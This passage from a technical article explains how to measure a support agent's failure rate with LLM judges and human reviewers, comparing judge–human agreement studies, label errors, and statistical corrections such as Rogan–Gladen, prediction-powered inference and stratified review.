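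Choosing between Qwen and Opus was harder. The researchers collected 96 queries on which the two gave different verdicts, and human reviewers agreed with Qwen on 57 and Opus on 39. If each were equally likely to match the reviewers, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time (p = 0.08). The company chose Qwen for routine work because it runs on the company's own hardware at about 1/300 of the price, which is a sensible reason when the evidence on quality is inconclusive.

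The results don't necessarily hold for other databases. On a public set of questions about financial data, Opus's false-flag rate rose from 1.6% to 7.5%, and gpt-5.4-mini's from 4.7% to 17%. Even if a judge has a good published score, a support team still has to test it on the team's own runs.

### When more judges help

Liu and colleagues found that combining two model judges, gpt-4o-mini and the stronger gpt-5.4-mini, worked less well than using the stronger one alone, which had a kappa of 0.63. When one flag was enough to reject a query, the weaker judge's many false alarms reduced kappa to 0.07. When both judges had to flag a query, kappa was 0.57, because the weaker judge missed some queries that the stronger one correctly flagged. The two disagreed on 154 queries, and the stronger judge was right about 142 of them.

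A majority vote of three strong judges (gpt-5.4-mini, Qwen and Opus) gave a kappa of 0.73, only slightly above Qwen's 0.72 alone. The researchers then accepted a verdict only when all three agreed and sent the rest to people. The judges agreed on 89.7% of the queries, and the kappa on those was 0.79.

That improvement came from leaving out about 24 difficult queries, so the 0.79 isn't comparable with the other kappas. The published scores imply that Qwen alone made about 18 mistakes on all 234 queries, while the panel made about 10 on the 210 or so that it decided. Even if people graded the remaining 24 perfectly, those 10 or so mistakes would remain, and nobody would find them by reading only the disputed cases. A team that uses a panel therefore also needs to check a random sample of its unanimous verdicts.

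Adding gpt-4o-mini as a fourth judge cut the share of unanimous verdicts to 29%, which would have left most of the work to people. Liu and colleagues recommend testing a new judge on labelled cases before adding it, and counting how often each judge is right when the new one disagrees with the existing ones. A split of 142 to 12 means the weaker judge should be left out. When gpt-5.4-mini and Qwen disagreed, the split was 12 to 7, which suggests the cases were hard for both, though 19 cases are too few to be sure.

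Leaving 10% of cases to people can also be expensive. For the hypothetical support agent, people would read 2,000 runs a week, which would cost $15,000 at 15 minutes a run and $30 an hour. If the team used the panel only for its 1,000 refund runs, people would read about 100 of them, for $750.

### How judges compare with people on agent runs

Grading an agent's run usually involves more evidence than grading a database query, and several studies have tested how well model judges do this. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* uses 931 phone-agent runs, 47% of which failed. Nine graduate students labelled the runs, two to four per run, and discussed disagreements to reach a final label. Before discussion, pairs of students agreed 88.4% of the time.

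The study then tested six judge setups with each of five models. Between 76% and 91% of the time, the 30 combinations gave the right verdict, meaning the one that matched labels people had already discussed and corrected. The best judges' scores are higher than the students' figure, but the two aren't directly comparable because the students' figure measures agreement between individuals.

Accuracy of 91% would also be much less useful to the support team, because its agent rarely fails. A judge that graded 91% of failed runs and 91% of good runs correctly would flag about 12% of the support agent's runs, more than three times the true failure rate.

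The models also erred in opposite directions. The researchers looked at runs that at least four of five judging methods got wrong. With GPT-5 mini, 30 of 48 were successful runs that the judges marked as failures. With Qwen2.5-VL, 71 of 78 were unsuccessful runs that the judges passed, often because they overlooked a condition such as "nearest" or accepted a partly finished task. A team that switched from GPT-5 mini to Qwen2.5-VL could see its measured failure rate fall sharply even though the agent hadn't changed.

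This study also gives some evidence for using the net detection rate. The judges whose estimates came closest to the human success rates tended to have high *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of good runs passed. Balanced accuracy always ranks judges in the same order as the net detection rate. By contrast, how often a judge was right when it called a run successful didn't predict how well it estimated success rates.

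Computer-use agents work through much longer tasks. Wang and colleagues had two people, working independently, answer questions about each step of the OSWorld-Pro tasks, and had a judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, answer the same questions. The table gives macro-F1, a score out of 100 that falls when a grader misses cases of a label or applies it wrongly.

| Question about each step | Kappa between people | Macro-F1, people | Macro-F1, judge |
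|---|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal was the agent working on? | 0.99 | 98.4 | 97.0 |
| Was the subgoal possible? | 0.85 | 91.6 | 61.9 |
| Did the step make progress? | 0.87 | 94.1 | 74.7 |
| Did the step complete the subgoal? | 0.94 | 97.6 | 94.3 |

The judge was nearly as good as people at recognising a completed subgoal but much worse at recognising an impossible one. People marked 15.3% of cases as impossible, while the judge marked 9.7% without reasoning and 5.1% at the highest reasoning setting. More reasoning made this error worse, even though it improved most other answers. A support team could have a similar problem with runs where the shop never supplied the information the agent needed, so it should test separately whether the judge recognises them.

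Judges of tool-calling agents can also produce different overall failure rates. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) describes a support agent that answers questions about a referral programme by looking up customer records and company rules. Four models judged whether its answers contained unsupported claims or broke a rule. GPT-5.5 flagged 8.6% of the answers and GPT-5.2 flagged 9.5%, but Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro flagged only 1.5% and 1.7%. All four judged this agent to make fewer errors than an earlier version. A judge can evidently be good enough to compare two versions but not to establish whether the failure rate is below 5%.

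Another judge in that project checked whether the agent had dealt with the customer's request and behaved appropriately, for example by not asking needless questions. The researchers studied where its grades differed from people's and revised its prompt, mostly by clarifying borderline cases. On 270 answers that they hadn't used for the revision, kappa rose from 0.37 to 0.60, and the share of errors caught rose from 42% to 75%. This is a much better result than in the prompt trials with SQL queries, and it is more convincing than a gain on the answers used for the revision would be.

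For some tool-calling runs, a team can check a judge against records instead of asking people to grade the outcome. *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) specifies which records should change in each of 258 simulated tasks and compares the records before and after the run. It uses model judges to assess how the agent and the simulated customer behaved. A support team could similarly check its judge's verdicts on thousands of refunds against payment records, though only for facts that the records show.

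### When the human labels are wrong

All these comparisons treat the human label as correct. When failures are rare, even a few wrong labels can make a good judge look bad. The hypothetical reviewer from earlier marks about 19 of 400 random runs as failed, but only 11 of those actually failed.

A perfect judge would flag just those 11, so it would appear to catch 59% of failures. The hypothetical judge, whose true sensitivity is 80%, would appear to catch about 49% if its errors were independent of the reviewer's. If the judge and the reviewer tended to miss the same failures, the comparison could make the judge look better than it is.

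Stoianov and colleagues found that their labelling software had added errors of its own. Support-quality reviewers had checked 1,025 answers from the referral agent, with three to five people on each, and the researchers counted an answer as wrong if at least one person flagged it. The GPT-5.5 judge disagreed with these labels on 291 answers and had a kappa of only 0.38. The researchers then reread all 291:

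| What they found | Answers |
|---|---|
| People had flagged a currency symbol that the labelling software had garbled | 70 |
| The judge had correctly flagged missing information that people overlooked | 40 |
| The judge had flagged an unsupported addition that people considered harmless | 67 |
| The judge had missed a real error | 103 |
| Other | 11 |

The garbled symbols had never appeared in the agent's answers. When the researchers corrected the labels in the first two rows, kappa rose to 0.62 without any change to the judge. But the judge and the reviewers disagreed on the 67 harmless additions because they were applying different standards. Reviewers could also see live customer records that weren't available to the judge.

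Some of the apparent agreement was also mistaken, because the judge and the human reviewers had flagged the same answer for different reasons. The researchers reread 124 answers that both had flagged and where the judge had reported only a broken response rule. In 69 of them, the judge had found a real violation, but the reviewers had objected only to a garbled symbol. Altogether, the software fault led reviewers to flag 139 answers, or 13.6% of the set.

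The corrected kappa is probably too high, however, because the researchers report no review of answers that both the judge and the reviewers had passed. Rereading only the disagreements can raise the measured agreement but almost never lower it, since an error that both missed still counts as agreement. A support team that corrects its reference labels should therefore also reread a random sample of the agreements. Before any grading starts, someone should also compare a few runs on the grading screen with the original traces.

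Even answers written by experts can be wrong. Liu and colleagues ran their four judges on 106 financial questions from BIRD, a public benchmark with expert-written SQL queries. Of the 65 queries that at least one judge flagged, the researchers concluded that 27 were faulty. One question asked about 2 September 1998, but the expert's query searched for 20 August 1997. Another asked for the oldest customer, but the query returned the youngest. A second person who didn't know the researchers' conclusions confirmed 23 of the 27.

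Meta's combined workflow uses a model judge to catch reviewers' mistakes as they happen. A reviewer first grades the run without seeing the judge's verdict. If the reviewer and the judge agree, that verdict stands. If they disagree, a more experienced reviewer sees both verdicts and the judge's reasons and then decides. Senior reviewers audit a sample of these decisions.

The table repeats the results given earlier for one agent (Agent A) and adds a second. As before, an uncompleted task counts as a failure:

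| | Agent A: failures caught | Agent A: good runs wrongly flagged | Agent B: failures caught | Agent B: good runs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 87% | 46% | 78% | 31% |
| People alone | 65% | 27% | 84% | 49% |
| Combined | 85% | 23% | 86% | 29% |

The judge was stricter than the human reviewers on Agent A and more lenient on Agent B. Using the judge and reviewers together gave the highest net detection rate for both agents, 0.62 for Agent A and 0.57 for Agent B, compared with 0.35 to 0.46 for either alone.

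Luo and Gao give no confidence intervals, and the figures for Agent A may rest on only 78 tasks. If so, the combination got 64 right and the judge got 59, a five-task difference that could easily be luck. The similar result for Agent B makes the combination's advantage more believable, but its size remains very uncertain.

The figures also show a limit of sending only disagreements to a senior reviewer. If the judge and the reviewers had made independent errors on Agent A, and the senior reviewer had always been right, the combined workflow would have caught about 95% of failures, but it caught 85%. Either the judge and the reviewers missed many of the same failures or the senior reviewer made mistakes, and the published figures don't show which.

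Later in Meta's project, the first reviewers' labels began to match the auditors' labels every time. Luo and Gao conclude that the audit could no longer measure the reviewers, and they advise against reporting any figure for them after that point. A support team should be equally suspicious if its second reviewers suddenly agree with every first grade.

### When experts legitimately disagree

Some disagreements remain after the team has fixed the software, supplied the missing evidence and clarified the rule. For example, two clinicians may reasonably differ about whether an agent should have told a patient to see a doctor that day. In the BIRD audit, 16 of the 65 flagged queries answered questions that had several defensible readings. Counting those flags as mistakes by the judges would have raised the number of false flags from 22 to 38.

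If reviewers disagree about a business rule, such as when a refund period begins, the person who owns the policy can decide. But when experts differ in their professional judgement, forcing a single verdict hides useful information, so it is better to keep each expert's grade and choose in advance how to count a split.

Suppose three experts each grade the same 400 runs. All three fail 8 runs, exactly two fail another 6, and only one fails another 10. The failure rate is 2% if a failure requires a unanimous verdict, 3.5% if it requires a majority, and 6% if one objection is enough. If the highest failure rate allowed for release is 5%, the choice of rule could decide whether the agent launches. A company might reasonably fail a run on one objection when the advice could injure somebody, and require a majority when grading ordinary quality.

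The team could also average the experts' votes, so that a run failed by one of the three counts as a third of a failure. This gives a failure rate of 3.8%, which is the chance that a randomly chosen expert would fail a randomly chosen run. Averaging avoids an arbitrary cut-off, but a manager deciding whether to refund or apologise to a particular customer still needs a yes or no.

The voting rule affects the judge's score as well. If the judge flagged 7 of the 8 unanimous failures, 4 of the 6 majority failures and 3 of the 10 runs with one objection, its sensitivity would be 88% counting only unanimous failures, 79% counting majority failures too, and 58% counting every run with an objection. Stoianov and colleagues saw a smaller effect: their judge's kappa rose from 0.38 to 0.43 when they required three people to flag an answer.

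It therefore makes sense to report the judge's results separately for unanimous and disputed runs. A judge that misses unanimous failures needs to be fixed. On disputed runs, the team can compare how often the judge agrees with each expert and how often the experts agree with one another, since no judge can agree with all the experts when they contradict each other. The disputed runs should still count in the failure rate. Leaving them out would make the judge and the agent look better, and they may be the runs where customers most need the agent to be right.

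## Combining human and model grades into one estimate

In a typical week, the hypothetical judge flags 7.6% of the support agent's runs, but only 3.45% of all runs fail. Suppose reviewers also graded a random sample of 400 runs from that week. The team can use the reviewers' grades to correct the judge's figure, or it can start from the failure rate the reviewers found and use the judge's verdicts to refine it. Both methods are roughly right on average, but the second is much more precise when failures are rare.

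### Correcting the judge's count

The share of runs that the judge flags equals its false-flag rate plus its net detection rate (sensitivity minus false-flag rate) times the failure rate. Rearranging this gives

failure rate = (share flagged − false-flag rate) / (sensitivity − false-flag rate)

For the support agent, this is (0.0759 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 3.45%. Statisticians call this formula the *Rogan–Gladen correction*, after Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, who published it in 1978 for medical screening tests. A test for a rare disease has the same problem as the judge, because most of the people it flags are healthy.

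The answer is exact here only because the calculation uses the judge's true error rates, which a real team would have to estimate from reference labels. If the team's estimate of the false-flag rate is one percentage point too low, its estimate of the failure rate will be about 1.3 points too high. A ten-point error in the estimated sensitivity changes the result by only about half a point.

The standard error therefore has to include the uncertainty in both rates:

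√( F(1 − F)/N + (1 − p)² × f(1 − f)/n₀ + p² × s(1 − s)/n₁ ) / (s − f)

Here F is the share of runs flagged, N the number of runs judged, p the failure rate, f the false-flag rate and s the sensitivity. Reviewers have labelled n₀ good runs and n₁ failed ones. With 386 good runs and 14 failures, the standard error is about 1.5 points, and most of it comes from the false-flag rate.

The 400 human grades alone would give a standard error of 0.91 points, so the team would do better to ignore the judge than to correct it this way. The correction uses the human grades only to measure the judge's mistakes and ignores that 14 of the 400 random runs failed, which is itself a good estimate of the failure rate.

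The ICML paper *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends a confidence interval built on this standard error. To make the interval more reliable in small samples, the method adds one imaginary right verdict and one imaginary wrong verdict to each group of labels, makes a similar adjustment to the judge's overall count, and shifts the interval's centre slightly. If the support team's judge caught 11 of the 14 failures and flagged 19 of the 386 good runs, the interval would run from 0.5% to 7.0%, which is wider than the Wilson interval of 2.1% to 5.8% from the human grades alone.

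The interval is wide, but simulations suggest it is reliable. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that caught 70% of wrong answers and wrongly flagged 10% of right ones, with 1,000 judged answers and 200 human labels. Their intervals contained the true rate close to 95% of the time. Intervals from the judge's uncorrected count almost never contained it, except at a few rates where the judge's two kinds of error canceled out.

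### When the correction beats human review

Lee and colleagues also work out when the corrected estimate is more precise than the same number of human reviews. Suppose the judge grades failed and good runs equally well, with a share q of its verdicts right in each group, and can grade as many runs as the team likes. With plenty of labels, the correction wins if

p(1 − p) > q(1 − q) / (2q − 1)²

If half of all runs fail, q has to be above about 85%. At the support agent's failure rate of 3.45%, it has to be above about 97%. If the judge's sensitivity stayed at 80%, its false-flag rate would have to fall from 5% to below about 1.6%.

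Few judges seem to be this good. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026), eight models judged each other's answers to MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with known answers. Only 6 of the 56 pairings would have needed fewer human labels than direct human review of random answers. On MMMU-Pro, a similar test with images, none would have. In one pairing, the judge was right 84% of the time, but the correction would still have needed four times as many human labels as direct review.

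Even those figures overstate the correction's benefit, because they assume free judge calls and an ideal mix of right and wrong answers among the labels. When Choi and colleagues included the price of the judge calls, each of the six successful pairings saved money only if a human label cost more than a threshold that ranged from $0.09 to $21.55 across the pairings. At $7.50 a review, the support worker's rate from earlier, five of the six would save money. Choi and colleagues tested only this correction, though, and other ways of using a judge are less demanding.

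The estimate's precision also depends on how the labels are divided between failures and good runs. Lee and colleagues give a rule for dividing a fixed number of labels after a pilot with about ten of each. For the support team's 400 labels, the rule gives 56 failures and 344 good runs, but the best division is about 25 and 375. The rule uses the judge's raw flag rate in place of the failure rate, which works well for accurate judges, but here the flag rate is more than twice the failure rate.

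A random sample of 400 runs provides 14 failures and 386 successes, which is almost as good as the best division. An even split of 200 and 200 would raise the standard error to 2.0 points. Collecting extra failures also takes many reviews, because nobody knows which runs failed until someone has reviewed them. The team would have to review about 1,600 random runs to find 56 failures, and those reviews alone would give a better estimate.

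### Starting from the human grades

In 2023 Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced *prediction-powered inference*, which doesn't need the judge's sensitivity or false-flag rate. It averages the judge's grades over all runs, then corrects that average by the gap between human and judge on a random subsample:

estimate = judge's average over all runs + average of (human grade − judge's grade) over reviewed runs

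Each grade is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. In the example above, the judge flagged 30 of the 400 reviewed runs (7.5%) and human reviewers failed 14 (3.5%), so the judge's rate was 4.0 percentage points too high. Subtracting this from 7.6% gives 3.6%.

This estimate is right on average however bad the judge is, but its standard error is about 1.17 points, which is still worse than human review alone. The number of false flags in a sample of 400 typically varies by about four, or one percentage point, and the correction includes all of that noise.

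The remedy is to give the judge less influence. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains the tuned version of the method, which can be written as

estimate = human average + λ × (judge's average over all runs − judge's average over reviewed runs)

The weight λ sets how much the estimate relies on the judge. Setting λ to 1 gives the plain version of the formula, and setting it to 0 leaves only the human grades. The estimate is right on average for any λ fixed in advance, and a suitable λ makes it at least as precise as human review alone. For the support agent, the best λ is about 0.35, which gives a standard error of 0.78 points. With that weight, the 400 human reviews combined with the judge's grades are as precise as about 540 human reviews alone.

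The judge's grades can show whether the random sample was unusual. If the judge flagged 9.5% of the reviewed runs but 7.6% of all runs, the reviewed runs probably had a higher failure rate than the full set. The formula would then lower the human figure by 0.35 × 1.9, or about 0.7 percentage points.

With pass/fail grades, the team doesn't have to choose a weight at all. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, show that the best estimate can come from the failure rates of flagged and passed runs:

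estimate = share flagged × failure rate of reviewed flagged runs + share passed × failure rate of reviewed passed runs

Human reviewers failed 11 of the 30 flagged runs in the sample and 3 of the 370 passed ones. The estimated failure rate is therefore 7.6% × 11/30 + 92.4% × 3/370, or about 3.5%.

The table compares the methods, each with 400 random human reviews. The intervals use the normal approximation and assume an estimate of exactly 3.45%.

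| Method | Standard error | Equivalent human reviews | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human grades alone | 0.91 points | 400 | 1.7% to 5.2% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.53 points | 140 | 0.4% to 6.5% |
| Prediction-powered, plain | 1.17 points | 240 | 1.2% to 5.7% |
| Prediction-powered, tuned | 0.78 points | 540 | 1.9% to 5.0% |

Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, the three methods that use a judge always rank in this order unless the judge is perfect. They also tested the methods on people's votes between chatbot answers, with about 40 to 50 human labels per comparison. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide for the tuned method, 35 to 44 for the plain one and 76 to 96 for Rogan–Gladen. By the usual formula, the human labels alone would give intervals 23 to 26 points wide, so these weak judges seem to have added nothing.

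A team can also use the combined estimate to decide whether to release a model. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes a test that assumes the failure rate is at or above the limit, and approves the model only if the combined estimate is convincingly below it. Comparing two versions of an agent requires the same correction. Arawjo warns against ever running significance tests on raw judge scores. He found that for many measures of agreement on numerical scores, false findings were most common when the judge and people agreed almost perfectly.

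### How many human reviews a judge can replace

Jane Paik Kim's *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* uses a closely related method, the *doubly robust estimator*, to plan the number of reviews:

estimate = (1/N) × [ Σ m + Σ (Y − m)/π ]

The first sum covers all N runs, and m is a run's chance of failure, predicted from the judge's verdict. The second sum covers only the reviewed runs, where Y is the human grade and π is the run's chance of being selected for review. The estimate is valid if either the predictions or the selection chances are right, which is why it is called "doubly robust". Since the team sets the selection chances itself, bad predictions can make the estimate less precise but can't bias it.

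The number of reviews needed depends on *R²*, the squared correlation between the human grades and the predictions. R² is 0 if the judge's verdicts reveal nothing about the human grades and 1 if they predict them perfectly. Suppose the team wants the precision of n* ordinary human reviews. If the judge grades N runs and people review n of them at random, then

1/n* = (1/N) × [1 + (N/n − 1)(1 − R²)]

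However many runs the judge grades, the number of human reviews, n, can't fall below n*(1 − R²), where n* is the number needed without the judge. In one of Kim's examples, a team wants the precision of 200 human reviews and has a judge with an R² of 0.70. If the judge grades 2,000 items, people have to review 65. Even with unlimited judging, they would have to review 60. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the same result as a rule of thumb that the number of human labels needed falls by a fraction of about R².

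The support agent's judge has an R² of only about 0.27. If it graded all 20,000 runs, the team would need about 955 human reviews to get the margin of about one point that 1,280 ordinary reviews give. However many runs the judge graded, the team would still need at least about 940. Needing 955 instead of 1,280 saves about 325 reviews, worth $2,400 at the support worker's rate or $12,200 at the specialist's. At the prices assumed earlier, judging every run costs between $210 and $4,200, so an elaborate judge could cost more than the support workers' time it saves. Judging only 5,000 random runs would cut the cost of judging by three-quarters and raise the number of human reviews only to about 1,005.

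The plan also depends on a guess at R², usually from a pilot. If the pilot estimate was 0.58 but the true value was 0.27, the team would plan 560 reviews and get the precision of about 755 reviews instead of the 1,280 it expected. Kim suggests planning with a deliberately low R² or trying a range of values.

All these methods treat the human grades as correct. With the error-prone reviewer from earlier, the combined estimate would settle on 4.7% with a misleadingly narrow interval, and more judging would not correct the error.

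### Why false flags matter so much

The judge's R² is 0.27, even though it catches 80% of failures and gives the right verdict on 94% of runs, because failures are rare. Only 36% of the runs it flags have failed, so a flag is weak evidence of failure. If half of the agent's runs failed, the same judge would have an R² of 0.58.

Reducing the false-flag rate therefore helps more than catching more failures. If the judge wrongly flagged 1% of good runs instead of 5%, the team's 400 random reviews would be worth about 925 reviews instead of 540. If it kept the 5% false-flag rate but caught every failure, they would be worth only about 650.

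This can conflict with the goal of finding failures to fix. An engineer who wants to contact affected customers may be happy to read two false alarms for every real failure. But a judge that produces so many false alarms is poorly suited to estimation, so a team might keep a separate version of the prompt for each purpose, or record the judge's confidence and use a stricter cut-off for the estimate.

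### Drawing reviews by the judge's verdict

Changing which runs people review can help as much as improving the judge. A random sample of 400 runs includes only about 30 flagged runs, but their true grades are the hardest to predict. The team can treat flagged and passed runs as two strata, much as it did with refunds and other runs, and divide the reviews by Neyman allocation.

That puts about 126 reviews on the 1,518 flagged runs and 274 on the 18,482 passed ones. On average, reviewers would find 46 failures in the first group and two in the second. Each reviewed flagged run represents about 12 runs, and each reviewed passed run about 67. With these weights, the standard error is 0.58 points, so the 400 reviews give about the same precision as 980 reviews of randomly chosen runs. With an estimate of 3.45%, the interval would be about 2.3% to 4.6%, which is below a limit of 5%.

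Researchers already use designs like this outside agent evaluation. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) checks software that redacts documents so that charging decisions can be race-blind. A language model assessed 4,879 documents, and a person reviewed a sample in which each short document had about a 1-in-26 chance of selection and each long one about a 1-in-140 chance. The study used these known probabilities to combine the two sets of assessments.

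If the team spent all 400 reviews on flagged runs, reviewers would find failures there but miss the 138 failed runs that the judge passes each week. The team would report a failure rate of about 2.8%, with an interval of roughly 2.4% to 3.1%, and could not tell from the data that the interval was wrong.

Even with 274 reviews of passed runs, the estimate depends on very few failures. In about one week in eight, reviewers would find none, and the standard formula would then put missed failures at zero with no uncertainty. The interval would typically be 2.1% to 3.4%, just below the true rate. An exact interval avoids this mistake because it allows for a failure rate of up to 1.3% among passed runs even when reviewers find no failures in 274. That would add about 1.2 points to the overall rate.

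The next table shows what 400 human reviews are worth when combined with each of three model judges. The reviews are either drawn at random or split between flagged and passed runs in the best proportion for each judge.

| Judge | Drawn at random | Drawn by verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 5% | 540 | 980 |
| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 1% | 925 | 1,350 |
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 5% | 620 | 2,030 |

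When the team picks runs for review at random, false flags are the largest source of uncertainty. If it picks them by the judge's verdict instead, people check many of the flags, so most of the remaining uncertainty comes from failures that the judge passed. The figure of 2,030 is optimistic, though. In about two weeks out of three, reviewers would find no missed failures among the passed runs, so the team would again need an exact interval.

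When a judge reports its confidence, answers can be sorted into more than two groups, but the accuracy of the estimate depends on how the reviews are divided among them. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's test answers by its stated confidence and simulated checking 200 of them. The typical error was 2.5 points when reviews were in proportion to the size of each group, compared with about 2.8 for a simple random sample. Dividing the reviews evenly among the groups raised the error to 4.6 points, because most of the reviews went to the few answers with low confidence.

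### When the reviewed runs differ from the live ones

The one advantage of the Rogan–Gladen correction is that it still works when the labelled and live runs contain different shares of failures, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both. Lee and colleagues show this in a simulation where the prediction-powered estimate becomes biased.

In the earlier test set of 100 failed runs and 100 good ones, human reviewers failed 50% and the judge flagged 42.5%. The plain prediction-powered formula would add that 7.5-point difference to the judge's 7.6% and give 15.1%, while Rogan–Gladen would still give 3.45%. Reweighting could correct the prediction-powered estimate, but only if the team knew each run's chance of entering the set.

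Rogan–Gladen can therefore use old labels. If the team pooled 13 weeks of random reviews, about 5,200, it could estimate the current failure rate with a standard error of about 0.5 points without any new reviews. But the estimate is reliable only if the judge's error rates haven't changed. If its false-flag rate had risen from 5% to 6%, perhaps because the agent's new replies are longer, the estimate would be 4.7% instead of 3.45%. If the false-flag rate had fallen to 2%, the formula would give a negative failure rate, which Lee and colleagues' published code sets to zero.

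Prediction-powered estimation needs no such assumption if people review a random sample of the current runs, because it uses that sample to measure the judge's average error on those runs, even if that error has changed. Lee and colleagues are right that the method fails with a calibration set from elsewhere, but a team with access to its live runs can draw a fresh sample. The choice between the methods therefore depends mainly on whether the human labels come from the runs the team wants to measure.

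### When there are few labels or few failures

The formulas for precision assume fairly large samples. Arawjo's software reports no statistics when there are fewer than 15 human labels. Even 15 would be far too few for the support agent, because 15 random runs would contain no failures about 59% of the time. When the reviewed runs contain no failures, there is no sign in the data that the judge is useful, so the best weight appears to be zero and the combined estimate is also zero.

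With only a few failures, the team can only estimate the weight roughly. The guarantee that the judge can't make the estimate worse applies to the best weight, not to an estimate of it. Arawjo's package pulls unstable weights towards a safer value and widens the interval to allow for the uncertainty. A support team could instead fix the weight in advance from earlier months, or deliberately set it low. Even a weight of 0.2 would make the estimate from 400 reviews about as precise as one from 500 reviews without the judge.

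Arawjo suggests that a judge is worthwhile when R² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use when it is below 0.2. Kim argues that even a modest R² saves some human work. Both can be right, because Arawjo is discussing evaluations of fewer than 100 items, where errors in the weight can cancel a small gain. The support judge's R² of 0.27 is probably enough with 400 human reviews and 20,000 judge verdicts, but not with 25 human reviews.

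Choosing which items to review as the work proceeds can also make an estimate's intervals unreliable. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) develops a method in which a model helps make that choice. On a dataset of rare events, the method's intervals contained the true value far less often than they should have. A support team can avoid much of this risk by fixing the number of reviews for each verdict before reviewing starts.

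A model judge can also be useful on some cases even when its grades add nothing across the whole sample. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (Xu and Sun, 2026) constructs a case where a model's predictions rise with the truth in one half of the data and fall with it in the other. The two patterns cancel, so the best overall weight for the predictions is zero. Using the predictions in only one half reduces the estimate's variance by up to 16%. Similarly, a judge grading a customer support agent might be reliable on refunds, where it can see the payment record, but useless on warranty questions. The team could then use its grades for refunds only and rely on human grades for the rest.

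### Assuming only limits on the judge's errors

Sometimes a team doesn't know the judge's error rates exactly but is fairly sure of their limits. Suppose past checks suggest that the judge catches between 70% and 90% of failures and wrongly flags between 4% and 6% of good runs. If the judge flags 7.6% of runs, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives a failure rate between 1.9% and 5.5%. This range needs no new human reviews, but it is only as reliable as the limits, and the team couldn't use it to show that the failure rate is below 5%.

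*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) combines such limits on the judge's error rates with human labels. Its method, *constrained maximum likelihood*, finds the failure rate, sensitivity and false-flag rate that together best explain all the human and judge grades, while keeping the judge's error rates within the limits. This stops a few unusual labels from producing an implausible estimate.

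The limits can come from outside knowledge, but Shen and colleagues calculate them from the labelled runs. For each error rate they use a 75% *credible interval*, a range that has a 75% chance of containing the true rate, given the data and a neutral starting assumption. If the support judge caught 11 of 14 failures and flagged 19 of 386 good runs, the limits would be about 62% to 87% for sensitivity and 3.9% to 6.4% for the false-flag rate. The limits tighten as the team collects more labels.

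A 75% interval fairly often misses the true rate, which biases the estimate. Shen and colleagues accept some bias to reduce random variation. In their tests, the method reduced the mean squared error, which reflects both, by up to about 9% compared with other methods that don't divide the data into groups. A version that set separate limits for different levels of judge confidence reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. The gains were largest when there were few human labels.

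Those are best cases. For the support agent, drawing reviews by verdict cuts the squared error of the tuned estimate by about 45%, so even a 30% reduction would be a smaller gain. Bias also matters more in a release decision than in a ranking of models, because it can put an agent on the wrong side of a fixed threshold. The method may still give a team with only a few dozen labels a useful provisional figure, especially if its limits come from earlier checks of the same judge.

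## Repeating the measurement as the rollout widens

A failure rate describes one agent working for one group of customers over one period. Each stage of a rollout changes at least one of these, and over a few months the team will probably replace the judge and revise the grading rule as well. The type of change determines which human grades the team can keep using.

### What each change requires

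| What changed | What may no longer hold | What the team should do |
|---|---|---|
| New customers or tasks | The failure rate, and the judge's error rates on unfamiliar requests | Have people grade a fresh random sample that includes the new customers |
| New version of the agent | The failure rate, and the judge's error rates on the new style of work | Have people grade random runs from both versions |
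| New judge model or prompt | The judge's error rates | Have the new judge regrade old runs that people have already graded |
| New grading rule | The human grades | Have people regrade old runs, then test the judge against the new grades |

A new judge is the cheapest change to deal with, because the human verdicts on old runs are still right. At the prices assumed earlier, running the new judge once on each of 400 stored runs would cost between $4 and $21. Even a small edit to the prompt warrants this check, since a new prompt was enough to turn the judge that Liu and colleagues audited from too strict to too lenient.

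A judge can gradually come to agree less with human reviewers even when it hasn't changed, which *PromptOps* calls *judge drift*. Regrading old runs won't reveal this drift, so the team also needs human grades on new runs. In the paper's experiments, the best time to recalibrate depended heavily on the model and the cost, so a fixed schedule may not suit every team.

New customers should form their own stratum for the first few weeks. Suppose the next stage adds 5,000 runs a week from business clients, and 8% of them fail. The overall failure rate would rise only from 3.45% to 4.4%, still below a 5% limit, even though the new clients were getting much worse service. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) simulated a mild decline confined to one topic. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected it, while one that tracked each topic separately sometimes did.

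### How a judge can invent a difference between versions

Suppose a new version of the support agent writes longer replies, and the judge wrongly flags 7% of its good runs instead of 5%. Both versions fail in 3.45% of runs, and the judge catches 80% of the failures from each. It would flag 7.6% of the old version's runs and 9.5% of the new version's, so the new version would look about 25% worse. With 20,000 runs of each, the gap would be about seven standard errors, far beyond the threshold of an ordinary significance test.

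Correcting the count with the old version's labels makes the mistake bigger. The Rogan–Gladen formula would treat all the extra flags as signs of real failures and give the new version a failure rate of 6.0%, about 75% higher than the old version's.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case where this kind of sharing reversed the result. Two models answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with known answers, and other models judged whether the answers were right. In biology, one judge had a net detection rate of 0.38 for one model's answers but only 0.09 for the other's. For one comparison, a correction that shared labels between the models gave the wrong ranking with high confidence. The judges treated the two models more evenly in maths, where the estimates were better.

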